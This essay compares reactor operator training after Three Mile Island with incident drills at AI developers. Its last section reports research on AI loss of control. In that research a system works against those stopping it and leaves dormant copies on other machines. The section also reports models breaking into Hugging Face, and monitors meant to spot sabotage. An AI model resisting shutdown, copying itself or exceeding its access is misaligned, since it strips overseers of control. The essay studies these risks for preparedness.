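# Reactor operator training after Three Mile Island as a model for drills at AI developers

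## What the operators at Three Mile Island had been trained to do

Nuclear reactor operators in the United States need a federal licence, which they get by passing written and practical examinations. To keep it, they must regularly pass further training and testing, called requalification. Much of this takes place in a full-scope simulator, a replica control room run by a computer model of the whole plant, where crews practise normal operation and accidents. The system took its present form after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when a licensed crew turned off most of the emergency cooling that would have saved the reactor.

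Several researchers and some frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have proposed or promised incident drills. The nuclear industry is an obvious place to look for a model because it has rehearsed rare emergencies for decades. Whether a training system built for reactor crews can serve AI developers depends partly on what it was supposed to fix, which is well documented. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, reported on the accident in October 1979, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses reactors and their operators, ran its own inquiries.

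### The cooling system

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurized-water reactor. In this type of reactor, water flows through the core at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at more than 300 °C. The water then passes through thin tubes in the steam generators, where its heat boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, to make the steam that drives the turbine. The pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's own loop, holds water at the bottom and steam at the top. Steam compresses much more easily than water, so it absorbs changes in the water's volume. Operators control the pressure of the whole loop by heating or cooling the tank's contents. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high.

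The fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6 per cent of full power, so a shut-down reactor still needs water. Unit 2 had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so its operators used the level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the system held.

### The accident

The plant was running at 97 per cent power when its feedwater pumps stopped, about 37 seconds after 4 a.m. Within two seconds the turbine shut down automatically. The steam generators could no longer remove enough heat, so the reactor's water warmed and expanded, and three seconds after the pumps stopped, the relief valve opened as designed. At eight seconds the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Pressure fell, and the relief valve should have closed at about thirteen seconds. It stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for the next two hours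 and 22 minutes.

The control panel light for that valve went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the light showed only whether power was being supplied to open the valve, so it went out when the command to close went through, whether or not the valve closed.

The emergency feedwater pumps had started, but a closed valve on each of their two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that indicated the valves were closed, and no one noticed for eight minutes. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the delay made little difference to the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

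At about two minutes, with the pressure still dropping, the high-pressure injection pumps started automatically and added around 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute, which was the right response to a leak. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising. Water was surging towards the opening at the top of the tank, and steam that formed elsewhere in the loop soon pushed more of it the same way, so the pressurizer filled even though the system as a whole was losing water. The crew saw the rising level and inferred that there was too much water. About two and a half minutes after the injection pumps started, an operator shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than a tenth of the original rate.

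Other instruments indicated a leak. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, but the crew discounted the reading because a seeping valve had kept the pipe hot for some time. The gauges for the tank that caught the escaping water were on a panel out of the operators' sight. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

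Soon after five o'clock the four main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The crew turned off two of them at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow through the core. The water then fell below the top of the fuel. At 6:22 the crew stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, but it was too late to save the fuel. About half of the core melted, although very little radiation reached the public.

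### The crew's training

Operators of these plants had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, a condition they called "going solid". Without its steam cushion, a small change in temperature or flow produces a large swing in pressure, which may break pipes or valves. In ordinary operation, a high water level in the pressurizer means the system holds too much water. The rule fails when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, and nobody had taught the crew that exception. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut the injection flow, told the Kemeny Commission that the fast-rising level had convinced him the system was about to go solid.

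The crew could not have encountered the exception in training either. They practised on a simulator in Lynchburg, Virginia, that belonged to the reactor's vendor, Babcock & Wilcox. The Commission found that it could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling reactor pressure, the combination the crew faced on 28 March. This was a failure of fidelity (how closely a simulator's behaviour matches the real system's) in the computer's physics model, so a perfect copy of the control panels would not have helped.

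Operators also had little time on simulators. Dave Lochbaum recalls in *Nuclear Worker Training*, a 2016 article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that many plant owners had no simulator and sent their staff to the vendors' sites. Access was limited during initial training and even more limited during retraining. By 2016, he writes, operators routinely spent every sixth week retraining in classrooms or simulators.

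Federal rules did not require more. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing History (1954–1994)*, the agency's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, did not want to license operators and thought plant owners should be responsible for their own staff. Congress overruled it in 1954, after a senator objected that an operator who pulled the wrong lever might affect the public as well as the company. The first regulation, in 1955, required a test and a medical examination and left the training to owners. Operators renewed their licences every two years by showing that they had done their jobs safely.

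In the late 1960s the regulator's staff expected newer and larger plants to run for much longer without stopping. Their operators would therefore see fewer start-ups, shutdowns and upsets, and skill that came from experience would fade. In response, new rules in 1973 made licence renewal depend on either a requalification programme or a fresh examination. Simulators were an optional part of the programme, and they had only to reproduce the plant's "general operating characteristics".

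Forrest Remick, a Penn State administrator who had worked as an operator, a trainer and an examiner, warned in 1975 that this was not enough. He thought training aimed at passing examinations and relied on rote memory, and he doubted that the examinations covered what mattered most for safe operation. The Kemeny Commission's findings support his criticisms. Three Mile Island's training programme met the NRC's standard, and its candidates scored above the national average on the licensing examinations. Yet the Commission called the operators' training "greatly deficient" and judged that even senior operators lacked the depth of understanding to cope with such a confusing event. At that time, a candidate could do badly on the emergencies section and still pass, because passing required only an overall mark of 70 per cent.

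The industry and its regulator had also concentrated on the wrong kind of accident. Safety analysis focused on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, where automatic equipment must act within seconds and operators have little to decide. Small leaks are more likely and develop more slowly, so operators have time to intervene and can make the accident either less or more severe.

### Davis-Besse, 1977

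Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, much the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, with a reactor from the same vendor. The feedwater failed, the relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators turned off the emergency injection. After about twenty minutes, they realized that the relief valve was open, and they closed the backup valve. The reactor had been at only 9 per cent power, so it had little heat to remove, and the core was not damaged.

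In February 1978, Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned in a memorandum that the operators' mistake at Davis-Besse could uncover the core if it were repeated at full power. He urged the company to give operators clear instructions about when they could stop the injection, but it sent out none in the thirteen months before the accident. The NRC also knew of the Davis-Besse event and did not warn other plants about the operators' error. By March 1979, the guidance the crew needed had been written down and circulated in an office in Virginia, but it had not reached a control room.

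### Whose failure it was

There is little dispute that the accident would have stayed small if the crew had left the pumps alone. The Kemeny Commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Within weeks of the accident, the NRC's chairman and senior staff publicly named operator error as a major cause.

The human failures the Commission identified went beyond the conduct of the four men on the night shift. According to the NRC's history, the Commission blamed the utility for inadequate training and the regulator for standards it called "shallow", and the NRC's own investigations agreed. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the nuclear blog Atomic Insights, goes further and argues that the crew did what their instructors had taught them. On this view, the error lay more in the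 training than in the men. The post adds that once the injection pumps were off, both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island were outside the conditions that the designers had analysed for a small leak.

*Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents*, which compares Three Mile Island with the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, instead traces most such "operator errors" to a poor fit between people and equipment. The valve light and the hidden tank gauges in the control room are examples. A *Book Review* from Ohio University draws the general rule that when operators are blamed for most accidents in one kind of system, the job itself may be impossible. It also describes how people who have settled on a first explanation treat later contrary signs as mysteries rather than as evidence against it, which fits the operators' response to the hot pipe.

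The most pessimistic account is *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow. He attributed Three Mile Island to four failures that coincided, and argued that such accidents are normal in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a note on the book from a US government patient safety site, a system is complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. It is tightly coupled when a process, once started, has to run to its end within a set time. In such systems, small faults combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone understands them. Good training and backup equipment reduce the number of accidents but cannot eliminate them. Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems with the worst potential for catastrophe.

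If he is right, a better simulator would have prevented this accident but not the next one. Other organisational researchers reply that some organisations run complex and hazardous systems with very few accidents, which they credit to constant training and close attention to small failures.

The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island met the same misleading signal and made the same mistake, so individual carelessness is a poor explanation. The Davis-Besse incident also weakens Perrow's case, at least for Three Mile Island, because by 1979 the combination of faults had already occurred, an engineer had understood it, and the remedy was a short instruction. Perrow's argument is stronger for faults that have not yet happened anywhere, which training can do least about.

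### Tabletop exercises, live drills and simulator sessions

Different ways of rehearsing an emergency test different things. In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through an invented incident without touching any system. This is cheap, and it shows whether the plan makes sense and whether those present agree on who decides what. It gives little idea of how they would perform at four in the morning with 100 alarms sounding. In a live drill, staff carry out the response against the clock, on real systems or copies of them. A drill can reveal that a phone number is out of date, that a key is missing, or that a step planned for five minutes takes forty. But staff still have to imagine the emergency itself if it would be too dangerous to stage.

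A simulator session fills part of that gap, because the simulated plant responds to whatever the crew does and the crew can see the effects of a wrong action. Rankin, Bolton and colleagues (1984) examined the case for simulators for the NRC in *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Operator Licensing and Training*. They reasoned that nobody can run an emergency on a working plant, and that a written or oral examination cannot test whether an operator notices the right signal, interprets it, tells colleagues and moves the right control in time. They found strong grounds for holding licensing examinations on a plant-referenced simulator, which copies a particular plant rather than a generic design.

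Rankin and colleagues had much less evidence about using simulators to train operators than to examine them. They admitted that research supported few firm statements about how well operators learned from simulators, and they relied on learning theory, experience in aviation and a panel of experts who met for two days in Denver. Research did not show that beginners needed high-fidelity simulators, or that anyone needed them to learn a set procedure. The experts thought high fidelity mattered most for experienced operators practising for emergencies that nobody had foreseen.

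A tabletop exercise at Three Mile Island might have exposed the crew's mistaken rule if someone taking part had read Dunn's memorandum. A live drill would have been unlikely to expose it, because no owner would jam open a relief valve on a running reactor to test the shift. The simulator was the natural place to learn the exception to that rule, but the one in Lynchburg could not show a pressurizer filling during a leak. More hours on it would probably have made the crew more confident in the wrong answer.

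## What the nuclear regulator required afterwards, and how well it worked

The NRC ordered better training and new emergency instructions within two years of the accident, but plant owners had until 1991 to provide a simulator on which the agency could examine their crews. The rules for accepting simulators changed again in 2001.

### From new instructions to new simulators

In November 1980 the NRC sent reactor owners NUREG-0737, a report listing requirements based on lessons from the accident. Candidates for an operator's licence had to study heat transfer, fluid flow and the control of a damaged core. The overall pass mark rose to 80 per cent, with a minimum of 70 in each section, including the one on emergencies. Each shift had to include an adviser with an engineering education. Owners also had to fit relief valves with indicators showing their actual position.

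NUREG-0737 also changed the emergency procedures. In 1979 a crew decided what kind of accident it faced and then opened the matching procedure, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions. The new procedures start from symptoms such as pressure, temperature and water level, so a crew can keep the core covered without knowing where the leak is. They also list the conditions that must all be met before anyone turns off the emergency injection. Bert Dunn had asked Babcock & Wilcox in 1978 to give operators roughly the same instruction.

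Regulatory Guide 1.149 followed in April 1981. It endorsed ANSI/ANS-3.5, an industry standard for how closely a simulator must match its "reference plant", the plant it copies. But the reference plant did not have to be the one where the trainees worked, according to *Task I.A.4*, the NRC's record of how it settled the simulator items in its post-accident plan, so crews could still train on an accurate copy of another plant's control room. Brookhaven National Laboratory found that existing simulators were acceptable only near normal operation and could not properly model a mixture of steam and water like the one at Three Mile Island.

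The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 directed the NRC to set requirements for operating tests (the practical part of an operator's examination) on simulators. The NRC did so in March 1987 by revising 10 CFR Part 55, the federal rules on operators' licences. The revision required every operating test to include a walk through the plant and a session on a simulator. The plant's owner could certify that the simulator was plant-referenced, meaning modelled on a specific plant, or ask the NRC to approve an alternative.

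Until its 2001 rule, the NRC had not treated time on a simulator as equal to time at the plant. According to the Federal Register notice of that rule, this was because the technology had inherent problems and uncertainties, and few simulators copied a specific plant. Industry and the public agreed. Even the 1987 rule required each candidate to make five significant changes to the power level or the chain reaction on the real reactor.

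The 2001 revision let candidates make those five changes on a plant-referenced simulator if it modelled the reactor's most recent fuel load and the exercise followed the procedures and script without deviation. By then the NRC had 14 years of experience with simulator examinations. The revision also ended the owners' formal certification of their simulators and the test reports they sent in every four years, which NRC staff had found to be of minimal value. Owners still had to test their simulators, correct the faults and keep the results for inspectors. If a simulator fails to behave like the plant, owners cannot use it for examinations or requalification until they fix it.

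### Checking the simulator and the operator

Part 55 defines performance testing as comparing a simulator with "actual or predicted" plant performance. For ordinary operation, engineers can compare the simulator's readings with the plant's. The 1985 edition of ANSI/ANS-3.5 allowed the most important readings to differ by about 2 per cent at steady power. For most serious accidents no plant data exist, so engineers compare the simulator with the predictions of a more detailed computer model, and the check is only as accurate as that model. Later editions of the standard added tests that run whole training scenarios, and the 2009 edition included simulator tests after a real event at the plant, according to the NRC staff draft *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations* (2022).

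Owners must build their courses by a method called the systematic approach to training. The NRC's *Subpart F* (2021), a preliminary draft of rules for newer reactors, lists its five elements:

1. Analyse the job.
2. Derive learning objectives from that analysis.
3. Design and run the training around those objectives.
4. Test whether trainees have mastered them.
5. Revise the training in light of how people perform at work.

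The fifth element was what the industry lacked after Davis-Besse, where a real crew's mistake changed nobody's course.

A licence lasts six years, during which the operator completes requalification programmes of up to 24 months each. Each programme includes a written examination, and operators also take an operating test every year. To keep a licence active, they must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. In *Answers to Questions at Public Meetings Regarding Implementation of Title 10*, published in November 1987, NRC staff explained that simply being present was not enough and objected to adding spare operators to a shift mainly to log hours. An applicant who failed the licensing examination could ask for two informal reviews and then a formal hearing.

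### A simulated accident at Grand Gulf

The NPR report *At U.S. Nuclear Reactors, Crews Train For The Worst*, published by WYSO, follows a crew at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi through a training session. The simulator matches the real control room down to the books on the shelves and the position of the trash cans.

The session began when a pump failed in the system that drives the control rods. While the crew was checking the backup pump, the instructors cut much of the plant's electricity supply. The rules required a rapid shutdown if the power did not return quickly. The crew ordered people out of the containment building, shut the reactor down and confirmed that all the rods were in and the pressure was stable. They worked from binders of procedures throughout, and one person called for everyone's attention before announcing each change in the plant's condition.

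Then the instructors opened a leak in a pipe in the reactor's cooling system. The crew now had to keep the core covered with water while much of the electricity was gone and the first pump was still out of action. They opened valves to lower the reactor's pressure so that they could pump in more water. The instructors stopped the scenario there and went over it with the crew. Pat Berry, who ran training for the plant's owner, thought it had gone well, though he said that crews occasionally end up in a simulated meltdown.

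The Grand Gulf scenario was a practice exercise. In a graded test, the examiners choose the critical tasks in advance. Under NUREG-1021, the NRC's examination standard, a critical task must matter to safety and have a measurable sign of success. The crew must also have a cue that the task is needed and be able to see the effect of its actions. In a scenario like Grand Gulf's, one such task might be to lower the pressure before the water level falls past a limit in the procedures. A crew that opened the valves too late would fail that task, even if it had handled the earlier faults well.

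Missing a critical task is normally grounds for failing the crew. Examiners also mark individuals on how they interpret alarms, use procedures, operate the controls and communicate, and senior operators on how they direct the others. Smaller mistakes lower the mark less, and the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) reports that the agency has tied the marking of mistakes more closely to their importance for safety. Operators who fail the annual test cannot perform licensed duties until they retrain and pass another.

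### Exercises outside the control room

Even if a control-room crew does everything right, the public can be harmed if nobody warns them in time. In 1979 Pennsylvania's officials received conflicting advice about whether to evacuate. Since 1980 the NRC has required plants to coordinate their emergency plans with those of state and local authorities and to rehearse them jointly, normally every two years. The plans cover evacuating or sheltering people within about 10 miles (16 kilometres) of the plant and protecting food and water out to about 50 miles.

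These exercises test decisions and communication more than operating the reactor. Plant staff have to recognise how serious the simulated accident is, notify the authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency and recommend how to protect the public. State and local officials then decide what to do. NRC inspectors assess the plant, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency assesses the authorities. NRC staff also take part. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) describes teams filling an operations centre in Maryland that is otherwise mostly empty, while the agency's regional offices join in.

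Between the large exercises, the NRC also tracks how often each plant's staff classify emergencies, notify the authorities and recommend protective action correctly and on time. It increases its oversight if the success rate over two years falls below 90 per cent. In 2011 it told plants to vary their scenarios more, partly because participants had learned to expect a large radioactive release at a predictable point in the exercise.

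### INPO

The industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. INPO accredits plants' training programmes, inspects each plant with teams of experienced staff from other plants, and circulates lessons from incidents. It gives each plant a rating, which it shares with the chief executives of other companies but not with the public. Poor ratings can raise a plant's insurance costs.

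The NRC came to depend on this body. With the 1987 rule, it stopped specifying training content and instructor qualifications, and accepted INPO's accreditation as evidence that a programme was adequate. The NRC acknowledged that its withdrawal could leave a gap, but its staff had judged INPO's criteria equivalent to its own. The NRC kept control of licensing. It also tested operators directly for requalification for several years, then in 1994 left those tests to the plants and began inspecting how they ran them.

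Peer pressure and licences both had limits. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that licensed operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been warning the plant's owner about its management for years.

### Evidence that it worked

US reactors became much safer by the usual measures. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times for every 7,000 hours of operation (roughly a year). By the end of the 1990s the figure was below one. The number of events the NRC classes as significant fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997.

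It is hard to say how much simulators contributed to this improvement. Most of the fall in automatic shutdowns came before the 1991 deadline for owners to have a simulator. Over the same years, plants rewrote their procedures, improved their instruments and maintenance, and began to share incident reports. Owners also wanted to prevent shutdowns because a reactor earns nothing while it is off. And because the rule applied to every plant, soon no crews without simulator training were left for comparison.

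When the NRC weighed the cost of better simulators in the 1980s, it had no study linking their realism to the rate of operator error. Its contractor, Pacific Northwest Laboratory, assumed a 30 per cent reduction in errors based on engineering judgement. For pressurized-water reactors, the NRC calculated that this would lower the estimated frequency of core melts from 8.2 to 6.9 per 100,000 reactor-years, or by about 16 per cent. It put the cost at about $1 billion, assuming 62 new simulators at $7 million each plus decades of upkeep. The 30 per cent figure is sometimes useful as a sign of what experts expected, but it is not evidence that better simulators reduce errors.

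The share of operators who passed the NRC's requalification tests also rose, from 83 to 91 per cent by 1991, the agency reported when it was preparing to hand the tests back to the plants. This suggests that the plants responded to being tested. It is weaker evidence of how operators would perform in a real emergency, because crews and instructors also learn what examiners look for, and Three Mile Island's operators had scored above average too.

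Experiments with crews in difficult simulated accidents give more direct evidence of how well the requirements worked. In a 1994 study for the NRC (NUREG/CR-6208), Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Peter Lewis recorded crews from two plants in 38 runs of two emergencies. One was a leak from the reactor into low-pressure piping outside the containment building, and the other was a loss of the water that carries heat away. The crews had detailed symptom-based procedures, which reduced the need for diagnosis but did not remove it. In a number of runs the procedures did not fully fit the situation, and crews coped by working out for themselves what was happening and planning ahead.

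A later international study, run on the Halden research reactor's simulator in Norway, tested operators on a situation very similar to the one mishandled at Three Mile Island. Fourteen licensed crews faced a ruptured steam-generator tube, and in the harder version a relief valve failed to close fully after they had used it. Seven crews had an indicator that correctly showed the valve as open, and all of them ordered the backup valve closed within the researchers' limit of five minutes. None of the seven crews whose indicator wrongly showed the valve as closed did so in time. The time limit was strict and the crews were not in their own control room, but a false valve signal still delayed well-trained operators three decades after Three Mile Island. That is a good argument for fixing the indicator as well as training the crew.

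### What the crews at Fukushima had not practised

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out most of the electricity supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, including the batteries that powered many of the instruments. At Unit 1, cooling depended on an isolation condenser, a system that removes heat from the reactor without pumps. A Japanese government investigation found that none of the operators on duty had ever actually operated it. They were unsure whether it was working, and managers elsewhere on the site wrongly believed for hours that it was.

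Japanese crews trained on generic simulators, and some American industry officials told NPR that US-style training might have helped. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists grants in the WYSO report that it might have changed the course of the accident a little, but he thinks such a long loss of power would have led to much the same outcome. Much of the work took place outside the control room, where people struggled to read dials, repair circuits and restart pumps. Several reactors were also in trouble at once, so no crew could count on help from the next unit.

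I think Lochbaum's point about where the work took place matters more for judging simulators, because a better copy of the Unit 1 control room would not have let anyone practise carrying a cable through debris in the dark.

In 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to keep portable pumps and generators, and to plan for losing power at every reactor on a site at once.

### The rules in December 2026

Part 55 still requires the simulator test, the walk through the plant and regular requalification, but the NRC is revising it. Executive Order 14300, signed by President Trump on 23 May 2025, gave the agency 18 months to complete a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). The first major change to the reactor rules under that order came only in October 2026, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale,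 2026). That change concerns the evidence applicants may use to support a reactor design and does not affect operators' licences.

A broader proposal would allow more flexibility in licensing control-room staff (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The NRC published the proposal on 24 September, with new drafts of NUREG-1021 and its simulator guide, Regulatory Guide 1.149, and took comments until 9 November (NRC, *Documents for Comment*). The existing Part 55 applies until a final version takes effect. An earlier draft of the simulator guide, which the NRC announced in April, would endorse the 2018 edition of ANSI/ANS-3.5 (NRC, *Draft Regulatory Guide*, 2026). A separate proposal from July could also change emergency planning (Nuclear News, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, 2026).

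In March 2026 the NRC approved a new inspection programme, and Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) reports a planned 38 per cent cut in direct inspection hours. Plants now run their own requalification tests and keep their own simulator records, so inspectors are the main outside check on both.

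## Drills at AI developers: proposals, promises and practice

In December 2023 OpenAI promised to hold safety drills and recommended at least one a year. By July 2026, only one of the companies answering an industry survey, the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), reported a full live drill in the previous twelve months. Researchers have recommended exercises too, but compared with the NRC's rules, their proposals give little detail about how often staff should practise, who should judge them and what should happen if they do badly.

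### What researchers have proposed

Several proposals concern loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of those responsible for it. In a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols, which set out who must be told and who takes charge as an incident gets worse, and then hold regular training exercises to check that the protocols work. The report's summary does not specify how often the exercises should take place or who should assess them.

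The missing thresholds would limit what an exercise could achieve. If a company has not decided what counts as an emergency, its first few drills will mostly reveal that gap. The gap is worth finding, but a tabletop exercise would reveal it with fewer resources than a live drill.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues are more specific about the content in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), which first circulated in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. They suggest regular tabletop exercises that replay past incidents and near misses, so that staff remember the procedures and the lessons. Developers, government agencies and companies that supply computing power could run them. The exercises would follow "blameless" investigations, which look for what failed without punishing the people involved.

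Replaying the Davis-Besse incident might have helped the crew at Three Mile Island, but replaying past incidents prepares people less well for one unlike any before it. Exercises are also a small part of the paper, which is mainly about preventing emergencies. Zhang and colleagues compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most to protect AI systems. Playbooks for responding to security incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important priorities. The paper proposes exercises to find gaps in the playbooks and clarify who has authority to make decisions. Four of its authors work for companies that sell AI security or monitoring services, and they disclose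 that those companies could gain business from some of the recommendations. The rankings are expert opinion, like the NRC's estimate of what better simulators would achieve.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) draws directly on nuclear practice. He distinguishes accidental loss of control, for example when many AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, when a system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, which he likens to trading halts on stock markets and to a reactor's SCRAM, or rapid emergency shutdown. For adversarial incidents he recommends a planned series of steps that people must authorise. Responders might first isolate the system, then cut off networks and computing power, and in the worst case shut down the electricity supply.

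Gruetzemacher's nuclear comparison is with the reactor's automatic equipment, not its crew. At Three Mile Island the automatic shutdown worked, and the crew's later decisions led to the damage. On that evidence, adversarial incidents need the most rehearsal, because they leave the most to human judgement. A drill could include one mistake that Gruetzemacher describes, in which responders lift the containment measures before they have removed the threat. They are then back where they started, and the system may have left dormant copies of itself on other machines. Like the operators who cut the emergency cooling, they would have stopped a safety measure too early because they misread the situation.

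None of these four works bases its argument for exercises on Three Mile Island. Other researchers have borrowed from the nuclear industry, but mostly for different purposes. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Koessler and Schuett of risk assessment techniques from nuclear power, aviation and finance. They also cite work by Buhl and colleagues on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Nobody appears to have worked out the comparison with reactor simulators in detail, including what an AI developer's simulator would model, who would train on it, and how anyone would check its fidelity.

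### What the companies have promised

The most detailed promise of drills is in the first version of OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). The Preparedness team, which tested models for dangerous capabilities, would manage the drills. A Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company would call for them "at a recommended minimum yearly basis". OpenAI wanted to build "muscle memory" by working out and practising default responses to foreseeable emergencies.

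The drills were also supposed to test how the response would hold up under the pressures of OpenAI's business and culture. This aim is unusual but sensible. Staff may know how to withdraw a model and still hesitate, because doing so would cut off paying customers or embarrass the company a week after a launch. A drill with only engineers would miss this, since the hesitation is likely to come from senior managers.

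The framework did little to enforce this promise. The advisory group could recommend a drill, but OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, subject to the board. The framework provided for independent audits of model tests and the resulting safeguards, but gave the auditors no role in drills. It also did not commit OpenAI to publishing drill results, so outsiders would have had no obvious way to know if the company skipped a year.

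The second version of the framework, from April 2025, does not appear to repeat the promise. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 describes an incident response plan, a written procedure for who does what when something goes wrong, but does not mention drills. OpenAI may still hold drills, but the public no longer has a stated schedule to judge the company against.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a shorter promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would write procedures for emergencies such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run exercises to make sure it was ready, but it did not say how often. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate.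 The 2024 wording is therefore poor evidence of what the company promises now.

Google DeepMind aims to inform the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Practice would help the company meet this commitment, which has no deadline, unlike the 15-minute rule for nuclear plants.

Several Chinese developers, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed a common set of safety commitments instead of publishing their own frameworks. They promise to have emergency procedures for security incidents, assign responsibilities clearly and make improvements afterwards. The clause on incidents does not mention rehearsal.

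### What the companies report having done

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveys AI companies for its regular safety index. One question lists five elements of an emergency response capability:

- a tested ability to return every user to an earlier model within 12 hours
- a tested ability to restrict what a model can do, such as browsing the web
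- at least one full live drill or simulation in the past 12 months
- a written emergency plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- a 24-hour line of communication with the relevant government agencies

The first two items concern whether the controls work, and the third concerns whether people can use them in an emergency. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), three companies answered in July 2025, and none reported a drill. Five companies took part in the 2026 survey.

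| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Every element except a live drill | All five elements |
| OpenAI | "Other", with a description of its response plans | "Other", with a similar description |
| xAI | Tested rollback and tested restrictions | Did not take part |
| Anthropic | Did not take part | "Other", with links to its policies |
| Google DeepMind | Did not take part | No answer shown to this question |
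| Meta | Did not take part | No answer shown to this question |

The Future of Life Institute first listed a drill at Z.ai in its index of December 2025, where it also credited the company with an incident commander and a duty roster. In July, Z.ai had reported no drill, so it presumably held one in the following months. The 2026 answer also covered the previous twelve months and might refer to the same event, so the public record is consistent with a single live drill.

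The survey does not show what Z.ai rehearsed, who took part or what went wrong. The term "drill/simulation" is loose, and companies might differ on whether an afternoon's discussion counts. Z.ai has not published a safety framework, so outsiders cannot compare its drill with any plan. The index's reviewers gave the company a D- overall, though they noted "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure".

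In its answers, OpenAI describes response leads, staff on call, thresholds for escalating an incident and playbooks that it keeps refining. It also cites its withdrawal in April 2025 of an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI says the full rollback took about 24 hours, twice the limit in the survey. In February 2024, Google similarly paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

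These cases are better evidence than a promise, because the controls worked on live systems. But both faults were public and embarrassing rather than dangerous, and neither model obstructed its withdrawal. Engineers could take the time they needed to keep the service stable. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) were breaking into other computers, they might have to choose between keeping the service stable and shutting the agent down quickly.

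OpenAI's responders must now pause an agent's activity when the company's monitoring system flags it as possibly dangerous, unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI says the monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

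The 30-minute rule would be easy to drill. Someone could send the people on call a realistic fake alert at an inconvenient hour, without warning, and measure how long they take to decide. The rule also sets a sensible default, which is to pause the agent if the responders cannot agree on what they are seeing. The crew at Three Mile Island had no such default and acted on their best guess. I have found no public report of how often OpenAI's responders have met the limit, in drills or in real incidents.

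Axios reports that Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether its AI monitors can spot sabotage than into shutting systems down automatically. Testing the monitors is necessary, but it is closer to an equipment check than to a drill in which staff practise responding to an emergency.

### Exercises beyond the companies

Some exercises concern what happens outside the company after a disaster. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely such event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

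The planning includes worst-case scenarios, but she found that it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, who might move quickly to restrict AI after a disaster. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams talk through a range of scenarios. Anthropic declined to comment. The exercises OpenAI described are tabletop ones, which would explain why it has not reported a live drill. A company that expects a crisis has good reason to prepare for the political response, but that preparation does not help the on-call engineer stop an attack.

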